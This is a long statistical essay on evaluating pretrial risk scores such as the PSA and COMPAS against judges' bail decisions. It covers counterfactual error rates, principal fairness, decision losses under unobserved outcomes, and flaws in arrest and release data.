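Suppose that 68 percent of defendants are released and have no new arrest when judges decide alone, and that 70 percent do when judges see the score. Unnecessary bail has then fallen by two percentage points, whatever proportion of defendants would not reoffend if released. If that proportion is 80 percent, unnecessary bail fell from 12 to 10 percent, and if it is 75 percent, it fell from 7 to 5 percent. The researcher doesn't need a record of what the judge relied on, whether an affidavit, the defendant's appearance or a hunch.

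The other kind of error is releasing someone who reoffends. Court records show this directly in each arm. (The 2025 article has a sign error in its explanation of the change in unnecessary bail, though its theorem is correct. A longer version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the right formula in its main text.)

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that evaluators can calculate the change in unnecessary bail from only two figures, both of which they already use: the share of defendants the judge releases, and the share of all defendants who are released and reoffend. The change in unnecessary bail is the change in the second figure minus the change in the first. If releases rise by five percentage points and released reoffenders by one, unnecessary bail falls by four.

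### When the subtraction fails

The score must affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's choice between release and bail. If a judge tells a defendant that the PSA rates him as dangerous, and this changes his behaviour, Y0 is no longer the same in both arms. Ben-Michael and colleagues call the required design single-blind, because defendants do not know whether the judge saw the score. This assumption is especially plausible in Utah, where defendants had no hearing at which they could find out.

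A more serious concern is that the analyses leave out release conditions. The Dane County judge could also order monitoring, drug tests or no contact with a particular person. If the PSA led the judge to release the same people under closer supervision, fewer of them might reoffend. In the subtraction, the effect of supervision would then look like a change in the judge's ability to distinguish people who would reoffend from those who would not.

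The score shown in one case must also not affect decisions in other cases. A judge who learns from the printouts that old missed court dates matter may start asking about them in every case, which would make the two arms more alike and hide some of the effect. Keeping only first arrests removes one source of spillover, because no one in the data has an earlier case in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues also cite evidence from the earlier Dane County analysis that is consistent with no spillover.

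### Changes in errors in the two trials

The following estimates apply the subtraction to each trial's published counts. They are in percentage points of all defendants, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. They do not adjust for defendants' features, and the Utah figures are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

| Trial and outcome | Change in unnecessary bail | Change in releases followed by the outcome | Change in total errors |
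|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, new arrest | −0.7 (−5.2 to +3.8) | −1.1 (−4.8 to +2.7) | −1.7 (−9.0 to +5.5) |
| Dane County, new violent arrest | +1.2 (−2.9 to +5.3) | +0.8 (−1.0 to +2.6) | +2.0 (−3.0 to +7.0) |
| Utah, new arrest | −4.4 (−6.0 to −2.9) | +0.8 (+0.2 to +1.5) | −3.6 (−5.3 to −1.9) |

Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjusted for recorded features, also found no statistically significant change in either kind of error or in the total in Dane County. The result was the same for white defendants, non-white defendants, men and women separately. The researchers describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the unadjusted intervals are wide enough to include an improvement of several points, so the interim data don't show that the PSA made no difference.

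In Utah, the share of defendants who were released and had no new arrest rose from about 16 to 21 percent with the PSA, so unnecessary bail fell by the same amount. Releases followed by a new arrest also rose, but by less. If a court considers one unnecessary bail decision at least a fifth as bad as one such release, Utah judges did better with the PSA. Imai and colleagues, whose own analysis also counts what happens to people given bail, likewise found that decisions made with the PSA look better the worse cash bail is assumed to be.

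The trials' results probably differed because of how strict the judges already were. The Utah recommendation was much more lenient than the judges, so when they followed it more often, they released more people, most of whom were not arrested again. In Dane County the recommendation was stricter than the judge, and when the judge followed it more often, some decisions became stricter and others more lenient.

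### Error rates and racial gaps remain unknown

A trial measures how much an error rate changed, but not how common the error was to begin with. In the Dane County arm without the PSA, 52.4 percent of defendants were released and not rearrested, 22.4 percent were released and rearrested, and 25.2 percent received bail. Combining the two arms puts the share of all defendants who would not reoffend if released between 53.1 and 77.6 percent, ignoring sampling error. The judge's false positive rate, P(D=1 | Y0=0), could therefore be between about 1 and 33 percent.

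The score's own counterfactual false positive rate, P(S=1 | Y0=0), is just as uncertain. Here S=1 means that the PSA recommends bail (Ben-Michael and colleagues write A for the recommendation). Based on the published counts, the rate in Utah is between about 7 and 68 percent, a wide range because judges released so few people. Randomising whether a judge sees the score does not randomise who goes free, so such a trial leaves most of the missing-outcome problem unsolved.

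Comparing false positive rates between racial groups also requires knowing what share of each group would not reoffend, which the trial doesn't reveal. Suppose the PSA reduces unnecessary bail in each of two groups by two percentage points, measured as a share of all defendants in the group. If 80 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other would not reoffend, their false positive rates fall by 2/0.80 = 2.5 points and 2/0.50 = 4 points. Without those percentages, the trial can show that unnecessary bail became less common in both groups, but not whether the gap between their false positive rates grew or shrank, or which group had the higher rate at the start. Even a very large trial could not test for counterfactual equalised odds without additional assumptions.

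### Replacing the judge with the recommendation

Neither trial let the PSA decide a case by itself, but researchers can still calculate what it recommended in every case and compare this with the judge's decision. The judge's errors can differ from the PSA's only in cases where the two disagree. The record shows which was right when the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended bail, but Y0 is missing when the judge set bail and the PSA recommended release.

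In the Dane County arm without the PSA, the judge released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail and set bail for 89 people for whom it recommended release. Suppose, for illustration, that 130 of the 195 had no new arrest and 65 had one. Following the PSA would have added 130 unnecessary bail decisions and avoided at most 89, whatever those 89 people would have done if released. Unnecessary bail would therefore have risen by at least 41 cases in 943, or 4.3 percentage points.

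Total errors are harder to compare. Following the PSA would have added 130 errors and removed 65 among the 195 people the judge released. Among the other 89, it could have removed up to 89 errors or added up to 89. The total could therefore fall by up to 24 or rise by up to 154, a change of between −2.5 and +16.3 percentage points.

The width of this range is twice the share of cases in which the judge set bail and the PSA recommended release. A trial with two arms can narrow the range. As D'Amour explains, in one arm the judge may release more of the people who stay out of trouble, and in the other more of those who don't, so the researcher can use the more informative arm for each outcome. The gain is limited because nobody can observe how the same judge would have decided the same case in the other arm.

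Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated such ranges from the real outcomes, with intervals for sampling error. The table shows where the results were clear enough to rank the PSA alone against the judge alone, with new arrest as the outcome.

| Defendants | Unnecessary bail under the PSA alone | Total errors under the PSA alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | Higher | Unclear |
| Non-white | Higher | Higher |
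| White | Unclear | Unclear |

The differences in releases followed by a new arrest were generally not significant. For new violent arrests, the longer 2024 version reports that the PSA alone produced more unnecessary bail in every group and more total errors overall. Such arrests occur in only about 5 percent of cases, so nearly every bail decision counts as unnecessary by this measure. Recommendations that call for bail more often than the judge imposes it will therefore almost always look worse.

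The ranking also depends on how the two errors are weighted. When the outcome is any new arrest, the judge is clearly better than the PSA alone only if one unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by an arrest. The threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent arrests. No weighting between 0.01 and 100 made the PSA alone clearly better. For white defendants and for women, neither was clearly better on new arrests or missed court dates at any weighting.

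These results are good evidence that Dane County should not have replaced its judge with this recommendation. They are weaker evidence against the PSA scores themselves, because the county's own matrix turned the scores into recommendations. With the same scores, a matrix that recommended bail less often would have led to less unnecessary bail.

### A language model and a mixed rule

The same method can evaluate a decision-maker that had no part in the trial, if researchers can calculate its choice in every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, an open language model. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the PSA's inputs for each person, and described the risks of needless jailing and of reoffending. They asked it to choose between release and cash bail and to give a reason. They set the model so that the same prompt always produced the same answer.

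Llama 3 would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge, both overall and among white defendants, non-white defendants, men and women. The difference in releases followed by a new arrest was generally not significant. Llama 3 is old by late-2026 standards and saw neither the affidavit nor the hearing, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model with the full file would perform.

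Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for simple rules, based on the PSA's three scores, for when the PSA might help. They required that a higher score never make a rule less likely to use the PSA. Under the best rules, the judge would see the PSA, or be told to follow it, only when the violence flag was on and both other scores were fairly high. Showing it only in those cases would have reduced total errors for new arrests by about one percentage point compared with never showing it. The rule for following the PSA had a guaranteed improvement of 0.4 percentage points.

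### The limits of the method in Utah

The comparison with the judge was informative in Dane County because the judge rarely set bail against the PSA's advice. In Utah, judges did so in 52.7 percent of all cases in the arm where they had not seen the PSA. Data from that arm alone are consistent with anything from a 49-percentage-point reduction in unnecessary bail to a 4-point increase if the recommendation had replaced the judges. The PSA might therefore have been a large improvement, but the randomisation cannot establish that it was.

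To evaluate the PSA alone in Utah, Imai and colleagues went back to assuming no unmeasured confounding. This assumption is unusually plausible there because they obtained the files the judges had read, including the affidavits. Because affidavits are free text and no two are the same, the researchers could not match people with identical files. They instead used a language model to turn each affidavit into numbers, then trained a neural network to reduce those numbers to the features that predict the judge's decision and the outcome. The estimates are reliable only if the network kept everything in the text that mattered to both the decision and the outcome.

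## Adding the outcome under detention

Suppose two men would each miss a court date if a judge released them without payment. With cash bail, the first would come to court because he would have money to lose. The second has no transport and would miss the date anyway. Both have Y0=1, so a score that flags both makes no error by any of the measures described so far, but bail helps only in the first case. Y0 gives the risk of release, but a judge also needs Y1 to know whether detention or bail would reduce that risk.

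Y1 matters little when detention lasts for the whole follow-up period, because almost everyone then has Y1=0. It matters more for cash bail and for long follow-up periods.

### Four types of defendant

The two potential outcomes together divide defendants into four types, which statisticians call principal strata.

| Type | If released (Y0) | With detention or bail (Y1) | Effect of detention or bail |
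|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest | None |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest | Prevents an arrest |
| Rearrested either way | New arrest | New arrest | None |
| Rearrested only with detention or bail | No new arrest | New arrest | Causes an arrest |

Nobody can observe a person's type, because the court makes only one decision about each person. The type also depends on which outcome is measured and on the follow-up period, so the same person can be preventable for missed court dates and safe for violent arrests.

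Counterfactual error rates group these types in pairs. A false positive can be either a safe person or someone whom detention would cause to reoffend, and the second mistake is worse.

### Evidence that detention can increase later offending

The last type is possible even though jail prevents most offences while it lasts. A few days in jail can make a person lose a job, a home or custody of their children, and these losses could lead to later offences. Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, looked for these effects in Harris County, Texas, where more than half of people charged with misdemeanours stay in jail before trial. The data cover more than 380,000 cases from 2008 to 2013, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Findings from Harris County*.

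The researchers compared detained and released defendants after adjusting for the initial bail amount, criminal history, demographics, postcode, claims of poverty, the judge and 121 categories of offence. Detained defendants were convicted at a rate 14 percentage points higher than similar released defendants, and sentenced to jail at a rate 17 points higher. In a 2016 draft, Heaton and colleagues report that detention reduced offending in the short term, but by 18 months after the bail hearing it was associated with 30 percent more felonies and 20 percent more misdemeanours.

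This comparison assumes no unmeasured confounding. As a check, Heaton and colleagues used the timing of arrests, which affects how easily people can get bail money, and obtained very similar results.

*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) instead compared strict and lenient bail judges who receive cases almost at random. This design estimates the effect of detention on people whose detention depends on which judge they get. Detention again made conviction more likely, mainly through guilty pleas. It also reduced formal employment but had no net effect on future crime.

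A net effect combines two of the four types:

P(Y1=1) − P(Y0=1) = P(Y0=0, Y1=1) − P(Y0=1, Y1=0).

The right side is the share of people for whom detention causes an arrest minus the share for whom it prevents one. A net effect of zero means that these shares are equal, whether both are zero or both are 20 percent. Since jail prevents offences while people are held, a net effect of zero over a longer period suggests that detention also causes some offences later. A net increase like the one in Harris County is possible only if detention leads some people to offend more. The two studies find different average effects, but neither supports the assumption that detention never makes anyone more likely to reoffend.

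### Equal treatment within each type

Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that a court should not discriminate between people whom its decision would affect in the same way. Their criterion, principal fairness, is

P(D=1 | Y0, Y1, A) = P(D=1 | Y0, Y1).

Within each of the four types, judges must detain the same share of every group. The next table reworks Imai and Jiang's example, which has 500 people in each group.

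| Type | Share detained, both groups | People in group 1 | People in group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 20% | 150 | 200 |
| Preventable | 50% | 140 | 160 |
| Rearrested either way | 80% | 150 | 100 |
| Rearrested only if detained | 50% | 60 | 40 |

These decisions satisfy principal fairness but violate counterfactual equalised odds, applied here to detention instead of flags. Among people who would reoffend if released, judges detain 190 of 290 in group 1 (66 percent) and 160 of 260 in group 0 (62 percent). Among people who would not, they detain 29 percent of group 1 and 25 percent of group 0. The first gap arises because a larger share of group 1's would-be reoffenders would be rearrested either way, and judges detain that type most often. Judges could close this gap by detaining 56 percent of preventable people in group 0 instead of 50 percent, but they would then treat preventable people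 differently by group.

The two criteria are equivalent if Y1 is the same for everyone. This is nearly true when the outcome is arrest before the case ends and D=1 means detention for that whole period. More generally, Imai and Jiang proved that principal fairness implies counterfactual equalised odds if, among people with the same Y0, the same share of each group has Y1=1. The criteria can conflict when D=1 means cash bail or when the follow-up continues after people leave jail.

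If the groups contained the same mix of all four types, principal fairness would also guarantee equal overall detention rates and equal error rates on recorded outcomes. Imai and Jiang think the groups are unlikely to have the same mix, because discrimination affects people's circumstances, which affect how they respond to detention or release. A court could compare only people in similar circumstances, but Imai and Jiang warn that this can excuse discrimination when the circumstances are close proxies for race.

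Principal fairness can also conflict with Kusner's criterion. In another of Imai and Jiang's examples, a feature X runs from 0 to 1, is unrelated to reoffending and tends to be higher in group 1. A rule that detains everyone with X of at least 0.4 does not use race and satisfies Kusner's criterion. But within every type, it detains 84 percent of group 1 and 36 percent of group 0. Raising the threshold to 0.8 for group 1 alone lowers that group's figure to 36 percent, so the rule satisfies principal fairness. It then violates Kusner's criterion, because a person with X of 0.6 would be released in group 1 but detained in group 0.

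Principal fairness does not require good decisions. In the example with four types, judges detain 80 percent of people who would reoffend even if detained, but only half of those whom detention would stop from reoffending. A court could satisfy the criterion by detaining everyone of the safe type and releasing everyone of the preventable type.

### Why nobody can count the types

To check principal fairness, a researcher has to know what share of each group belongs to each type. Suppose there is no unmeasured confounding, so the researcher can learn from court records that 40 percent of defendants would have a new arrest if released and 15 percent would have one with bail. If bail never causes an arrest, everyone in the 15 percent would also have been arrested if released. Then 60 percent of defendants are safe, 25 percent are preventable and 15 percent would be rearrested either way.

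Under the same assumption, Imai and Jiang can calculate how often judges set bail for each type. Anyone released without a new arrest must be safe. If these people make up 48 percent of all defendants, and safe people make up 60 percent, then judges set bail for the remaining 12 percent, which is 20 percent of safe defendants. Anyone arrested again after bail must belong to the type rearrested either way. If these people make up 12 percent of all defendants, and the whole type makes up 15 percent, then judges set bail for 80 percent of that type. Repeating the calculation for each racial group tests principal fairness.

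Without the assumption, bail could harm anywhere from 0 to 15 percent of defendants, and the other shares shift to match.

| Type | Bail harms nobody | Bail harms 5% | Bail harms 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 55% | 45% |
| Preventable | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| Rearrested either way | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| Rearrested only with bail | 0% | 5% | 15% |

Every column gives the same two rates, 40 and 15 percent. Even a perfect experiment that assigned bail by lottery could not show which column is correct, because it would show only one outcome for each person. The assumption that would identify the correct column is doubtful for later offending, given the evidence from Harris County.

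### Comparing decisions without counting the types

Even without knowing these shares, a court may be able to choose between two ways of making decisions. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, start from a loss, a number for how bad a decision is for a person with given values of Y0 and Y1. (A utility is a loss with the sign reversed. They use 1 for the good outcome, whereas 1 here means a new arrest.) A loss is additive if it is the sum of one part that depends on the decision and Y0 and another that depends on the decision and Y1. It may also include a part that depends on both outcomes, as long as that part doesn't depend on the decision.

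Koch and Imai assume no unmeasured confounding and that every kind of person has some chance of receiving each decision. Under these assumptions, they prove that the data identify the difference in average loss between any two decision rules if and only if the loss is additive. The data identify the average loss itself if and only if the loss can be written without the part that depends on both outcomes together.

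Suppose a new arrest carries a loss of 10, bail a loss of 2, and needless bail, meaning bail for someone with Y0=0, a further loss of 3. In the population above, releasing everyone gives an average loss of 10 × 0.40 = 4 per person. Setting bail for everyone gives 2 + 10 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.60 = 5.3. Both calculations use only the two known rates, so release is better in all three columns of the table, by the same amount.

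Suppose we replace the penalty for needless bail with a loss of 20 whenever bail causes an arrest that would not have happened on release. This resembles the medical principle "do no harm", under which causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Bail for everyone then has a loss of 3.5 if it harms nobody and 3.5 + 20 × 0.15 = 6.5 if it harms 15 percent. Release still has a loss of 4, so the better policy depends on the share of people harmed by bail, which cannot be determined from the data. The new loss is not additive because it applies only to people with both Y0=0 and Y1=1. A court may still have good reason to care about harm that bail causes, even though researchers cannot estimate it.

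If bail never causes an arrest, researchers can work out the share of every type from the data, and Koch and Imai show that any loss can then be written in additive form. Without that assumption, additivity lets researchers compare decision rules but does not help them test principal fairness, which still depends on the share of each type.

### What an additive loss can express

When a judge has only two options, any additive loss can be rewritten as a standard one, which depends only on the decision and the outcome that follows it. A court could subtract 3 from the loss for every release that ends without a new arrest, instead of adding 3 for needless bail. Releasing everyone then gives a loss of 4 − 3 × 0.60 = 2.2, and bail for everyone gives 3.5. The difference is still 1.3. The two versions always rank decisions the same way, because everyone with Y0=0 receives either needless bail or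 a release without a new arrest. The same fact made it possible to measure the change in unnecessary bail in the PSA trials.

With three or more options, an additive loss can capture regrets that a standard loss cannot. Koch and Imai describe a judge who chooses between release, supervision such as electronic monitoring, and detention. The judge might regret detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble under supervision. A standard loss for detaining someone doesn't depend on what would have happened under supervision, but an additive loss can include a separate penalty for each less severe option that would have worked.

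Koch and Imai interpret this as accounting for how difficult a decision was. A good outcome earns less credit if several other decisions would also have led to it. But researchers cannot estimate some reasonable penalties without further assumptions. An extra penalty for releasing someone who reoffends when supervision would have prevented the offence, for example, depends jointly on the outcomes under release and supervision. To estimate it, researchers must assume that supervision never causes an offence.

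### Triage scores and the utilities for Utah

In the Utah trial, D=1 means cash bail. A risk score estimates P(Y0=1), whereas a triage score would estimate how likely a person is to belong to each of the four types. A judge could then see whether bail was likely to change the outcome. Imai and colleagues developed a way of evaluating decisions with utilities that depend on both potential outcomes, and applied it to the Utah judges' decisions, but they did not build a triage score.

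They set the cost of a new arrest after release at 1 and varied three other numbers:

- **c**, the cost of cash bail itself
- **k**, the cost of a new arrest after bail, between 0 and 1
- **r**, the regret for setting bail when release would have ended without a new arrest.

They set the opposite regret, for releasing someone when bail would have ended without a new arrest, at r × k. This gives the following utilities:

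| Type | Release | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −rk | −c − r |
| Preventable | −1 − rk | −c |
| Rearrested either way | −1 | −c − k |
| Rearrested only with bail | 0 | −c − k − r |

When k is 0, what happens after bail does not count and only Y0 matters, as with a risk score. When r is 0, there is no regret and the utility is standard.

In the table, releasing a safe person carries a penalty of rk, although nothing went wrong. The penalty makes sense for a preventable person, whom bail would have kept from a new arrest, but under additivity it cannot depend on Y0, so it applies to everyone with Y1=0.

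These choices can reverse a decision. Take again a population in which 40 percent would have a new arrest if released and 15 percent would with bail, and let c be 0.3. The utility of releasing everyone minus that of setting bail for everyone is

c + 0.15k − 0.40 + r(0.60 − 0.85k).

| | k = 0 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | −0.10, bail is better | +0.05, release is better |
| r = 0.5 | +0.20, release is better | −0.075, bail is better |

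Release has lower regret when arrests after bail do not count. When they count fully, bail has lower regret, because the penalty for releasing people whom bail would have helped also grows.

### Arrest affidavits as a control

In the Utah arm where judges did not see the PSA, they set bail for many people for whom the PSA recommended release. Of these people, 14.0 percent had a new arrest within two years, compared with 9.8 percent of those whom judges released and for whom the PSA also recommended release. Bail may have caused some of the difference, or judges may have noticed signs of danger in the police affidavits.

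To separate these explanations, Imai and colleagues controlled for both the recorded features and their numerical summary of each affidavit. They had an open language model reproduce each affidavit word for word, then built the summary from the model's internal representation of the text. Controlling for the full text would have left too few comparable people, because each affidavit is so distinctive that it can almost determine the decision.

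The comparison between judges with and without the PSA does not depend on this summary, because when judges choose between two decisions, an additive utility can be rewritten in terms of actual outcomes, which the trial records in each arm.

### How the Utah rankings change

The published counts allow a rough version of this comparison. With the PSA, judges set bail for about 5.3 fewer people per 100, and about 0.8 more people per 100 were released and arrested again. About 14 percent of all defendants received bail and were arrested again, with or without the PSA. The next table applies the utilities of Imai and colleagues to these unadjusted counts and shows how high the cost of bail, c, must be before decisions made with the PSA rank above decisions made without it.

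| Regret for needless bail | Arrests after bail do not count (k = 0) | Arrests after bail count fully (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| r = 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| r = 0.5 | Any cost | 0.23 |
| r = 1 | Any cost | 0.31 |

In every row, a court that considers cash bail at least a third as bad as a new arrest would therefore prefer decisions made with the PSA. If the court considers bail less bad than that, the ranking depends on how it treats regret and arrests after bail. The last column is less certain because it depends on a 0.8-point rise in new arrests among all defendants, which could be due to chance.

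Imai and colleagues estimated the range of utilities that favoured the PSA, adjusting for recorded features and affidavits. Raising the regret r from 0 to 0.1 tended to widen this range, though the effect weakened at higher values of r. They report that raising k also generally widened the range, except for violent arrests when r was 0. In the unadjusted counts for new arrests, however, raising k appears to narrow the range when r is above zero, so the role of k remains uncertain.

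They also searched for the best simple decision rule, a tree with at most two levels of splits, under each set of utilities. As regret and the penalty for setting bail rose, the utility of the judges' decisions fell much more sharply than that of the best rule, with or without the PSA. This is partly because the researchers chose a new rule for each set of utilities, while the judges' decisions stayed the same. For missed court dates with r at 0.1, the best rule set bail substantially less often when missed dates after bail counted more heavily.

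The method can also evaluate the PSA deciding alone, but Imai and colleagues' discussion of their results does not rank it against the judges. The PSA recommended bail far less often than judges set it, so raising c lowers the PSA's utility the least, and the PSA alone must rank first once c is high enough. How high depends on what would have happened to the many people who received bail against the PSA's advice, so estimating that threshold does require assuming no unmeasured confounding.

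Because the Utah analysis has only two decisions, standard utilities could produce all the same rankings. A court would give a credit of r for each release without a new arrest and rk for each bail decision without a new arrest. The regret terms may help a court decide what it values, but they do not add information about who belongs to which type.

Utah judges had four options: release, low cash bail, high cash bail and detention without bail. With four options there are 16 types of person and 64 utilities to specify. Imai and colleagues extend their additive utility to this case, but they attach the same regret to an unchosen option whichever option the judge picked. By Koch and Imai's result, such a utility can still be rewritten as a standard one. For a utility that can't be rewritten this way, the regret would also have to depend on the judge's choice. For example, it could be larger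 for detaining someone who would have done well on release than for setting low bail for the same person.

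## What counts as release and as reoffending

So far, Y0 has stood for a single outcome, what a person would do if released. But a judge can release someone on a promise to return, under supervision or on payment of bail, and the person may leave jail after one day or after thirty. "Reoffending" can mean an offence, an arrest or a conviction. Researchers have to define both terms before they can estimate anything, and studies of bail have defined them differently.

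| Data | Who counts as released | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, comparison of judges | Anyone freed before trial, including people who paid bail | Missed court date or new arrest before the case ends |
| PSA trials in Dane County and Utah | Anyone the judge did not require to pay | New arrest within one year (Dane County); new arrest or citation within two years (Utah) |
| Pennsylvania bail records | Anyone who paid bail or lost it by missing court | Missed court date |
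| Broward County, COMPAS | Anyone who left jail within three days | New arrest within two years |

### Versions of release

Liu and colleagues describe bail as a chain of events in which the judge sets an amount and the defendant then pays or does not. The same bail order can therefore lead to one person's release and another's detention, and those who pay have a financial reason to return to court.

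This creates a problem for consistency, the assumption that the record of a released person shows that person's Y0. The record really shows what the person did under one version of release. Suppose released people with the same features received versions 1 to K. Let qₖ be the share who received version k, and let rₖ be the rate at which they reoffended. The outcome model then estimates

μ0 = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₖrₖ,

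which depends on the court's past mix of conditions as well as on the defendants.

Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 defendants, 400 of them flagged. If released on their own recognizance, 70 percent of flagged people and 20 percent of unflagged people in each group would miss court, so the counterfactual false positive rate is 20 percent in both. Supervision halves the risk of missing court, and the court supervises half of the flagged people it releases in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Flagged people released in group 1 then miss court 52.5 percent of the time, so the standard method gives 190 as the number of the group's 400 flagged people who would attend, instead of the correct 120. The estimated false positive rate is 190/670, or 28 percent, in group 1 and 20 percent in group 0. Past supervision distorts the estimate in the same way that past detention distorts observed error rates.

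An analyst can define Y0 as the outcome on own recognizance and use only people released that way. Positivity is then harder to satisfy, because a court that routinely supervises high-risk people will release few flagged people on own recognizance. The alternative is to define Y0 as the outcome under the court's usual release conditions. That definition is reasonable for one court with stable policies, but the results may not apply in another county.

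"Supervised release" means different things in different places. Liu and colleagues report that it means electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, while a pilot programme in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. In an exploratory analysis of Cook County data, they estimated that supervision reduced missed court dates more for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or Hispanic white defendants. If that is right, a score with equal error rates across these groups for people released on their own recognizance could have unequal error rates for people under supervision.

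People who can pay bail may have steadier jobs or more family support than people who cannot, and these advantages may also help them get to court. If so, an analyst who uses the outcomes of people who paid to predict the outcomes of people who could not will underestimate the second group's risk, unless the data include wealth and family support.

The file does not always show who was free. Steging and Zbiegień classed defendants with unpaid or partly paid bail as detained, and 99.3 percent of them came to court. They also classed defendants as detained if their cases were marked "bond terminated", a status that covers dismissals, transfers and other endings. But about 6 percent of those defendants missed court, compared with 3.8 percent in the whole dataset, so many of them were probably free.

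Comparing strict and lenient judges does not remove the problem. If lenient judges also impose fewer conditions on release, their defendants' outcomes differ because of both the release decisions and the conditions, which violates the exclusion restriction.

### Spillovers between defendants

Consistency usually comes with a second assumption, no interference, which means that one person's outcome does not depend on decisions about other people. This assumption can fail when support services are limited. Suppose a pretrial office can call only 200 people before their hearings, and that 10 percent of people who get a call miss court, compared with 20 percent of people who don't. If the court releases 200 people, 10 percent miss court. If it releases 400, the rate rises to 15 percent because half of them get no call, even though the defendants themselves haven't changed.

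Such spillovers matter most for estimates of what would happen if a court released everyone. The extrapolated curves for New York City describe one judge who releases everyone while other judges continue as before. If every judge released everyone, the extra demand might strain support services, and the risk on release could rise. Funding can also change the risk, because a pilot programme may end or expand after researchers have collected their data.

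### What the COMPAS data record

ProPublica's Broward County data include the dates when people entered and left jail but not the judge's pretrial decision, so researchers have to infer it, as Mishler and colleagues did with their three-day cut-off. A two-day stay could mean that a judge released the person or that the case ended quickly. If someone stayed ten days, the judge could have set bail on the first day and the family could have taken nine more to raise the money.

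*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists several defects in these data. One is that the two-year follow-up continues after the case has closed, so the outcome includes arrests that no pretrial decision could have prevented. For someone who left jail within three days, Y covers the time before trial, any sentence and the months after it. For someone held longer, Y covers detention and then an unknown period of freedom, so it is neither the outcome under continued detention nor the outcome on immediate release.

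Differences in time at liberty can by themselves create a false disparity between groups. Suppose a person who is free for 24 months has a 50 percent chance of a new arrest, with the same risk in every month of freedom. If the person spends 12 of those months in jail, the chance falls to 29 percent. Now suppose two groups each have 400 flagged people and 600 unflagged people, and that 70 percent of the flagged and 20 percent of the unflagged would have a new arrest over 24 months of freedom. If half of group 1's flagged members spend 12 of those months in prison after conviction, the false positive rate appears to be 26 percent in group 1 and 20 percent in group 0. Adjusting for pretrial detention won't correct this, because all of these people may have been free before trial. Analysts can instead compare arrests per day at liberty, but they must then assume that risk does not change much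 over time.

Another defect is that follow-up periods differ between people with and without a new arrest. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* explains that ProPublica required two full years of records for people without a new arrest, but not for people who had been arrested again. For example, someone scored 18 months before the records ended would be in the data only if police had arrested them again. The two-year dataset therefore contained over 40 percent more reoffenders than it should have.

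The mistake barely changed the error rates because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not. Precision, the share of flagged people who reoffended, is more sensitive because it depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. For a score that flags 65 percent of reoffenders and 33 percent of others, lowering the reoffending rate from the inflated 45.1 percent to the corrected 36.2 percent reduces precision from 62 to 53 percent.

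Bao and colleagues also question the data on race and criminal history. COMPAS treats Hispanic as a race, though it is usually classed as an ethnicity. They cite a study of other criminal justice data in which officers recorded the same person's race inconsistently, except for people they identified as Black. They also quote Sandra Mayson, a legal scholar and former public defender in New Orleans, who said that police there arrested Black men for trivial things all the time, so three past arrests meant less for a Black man than for a white man.

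They advise researchers to stop using COMPAS as a generic test of new fairness methods and to use well-designed simulations instead. Some researchers accept the criticism but still report COMPAS results so that readers can compare methods. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) does this but warns that reliable ground truth is not available. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, says the data drew attention to algorithmic fairness but warns that a model's true fairness may differ significantly from its fairness as measured on biased data. Researchers can use the data to check that a method runs and to see roughly what it does, but the data are a poor basis for estimating how COMPAS affects people awaiting a judge's decision on release.

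### Rearrest as a stand-in for offending

Even with perfect records of release, arrests would be a flawed measure of reoffending, because police never learn of many offences and arrest some people who have committed none. Prosecutors also drop cases, so not every arrest leads to a conviction. Missed court dates are a similarly flawed measure of flight. Bao and colleagues point out that courts accept flight as a reason for detention, but "failure to appear" also covers people who could not get time off work or find transport.

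Let Y0\* be 1 if a person would commit an offence on release and 0 if not, while Y0 still means rearrest. Suppose each of two groups contains 1,000 people, of whom 400 would offend. Police would arrest 75 percent of the offenders in group 1, 50 percent of those in group 0, and nobody else. The score satisfies counterfactual equalised odds for rearrest, with a false positive rate of 20 percent and a false negative rate of 30 percent in both groups. Suppose also that it flags 70 percent of offenders in each group, whether or not police would arrest them.

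| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Would offend | 400 | 400 |
| Would be rearrested | 300 | 200 |
| Flagged, among people not rearrested | 140 of 700 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Offenders who escape arrest | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged, among those who escape arrest | 70 | 140 |
| Flagged, among people who would not offend | 70 of 600 (11.7%) | 20 of 600 (3.3%) |

People who would not offend are three and a half times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the more heavily policed group than if they belong to the less policed group, group 0. The error rates for rearrest are equal and don't show this difference, because many of the people counted as false positives in group 0 did offend but were not caught.

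The result depends on which offenders escape arrest. If the score flags only 30 percent of these uncaught offenders, the false positive rates for offending are 18 and 17 percent, but the false negative rates are 40 percent in group 1 and 50 percent in group 0. As long as the score flags the same share of uncaught offenders in both groups, no value of that share makes both error rates equal across the groups.

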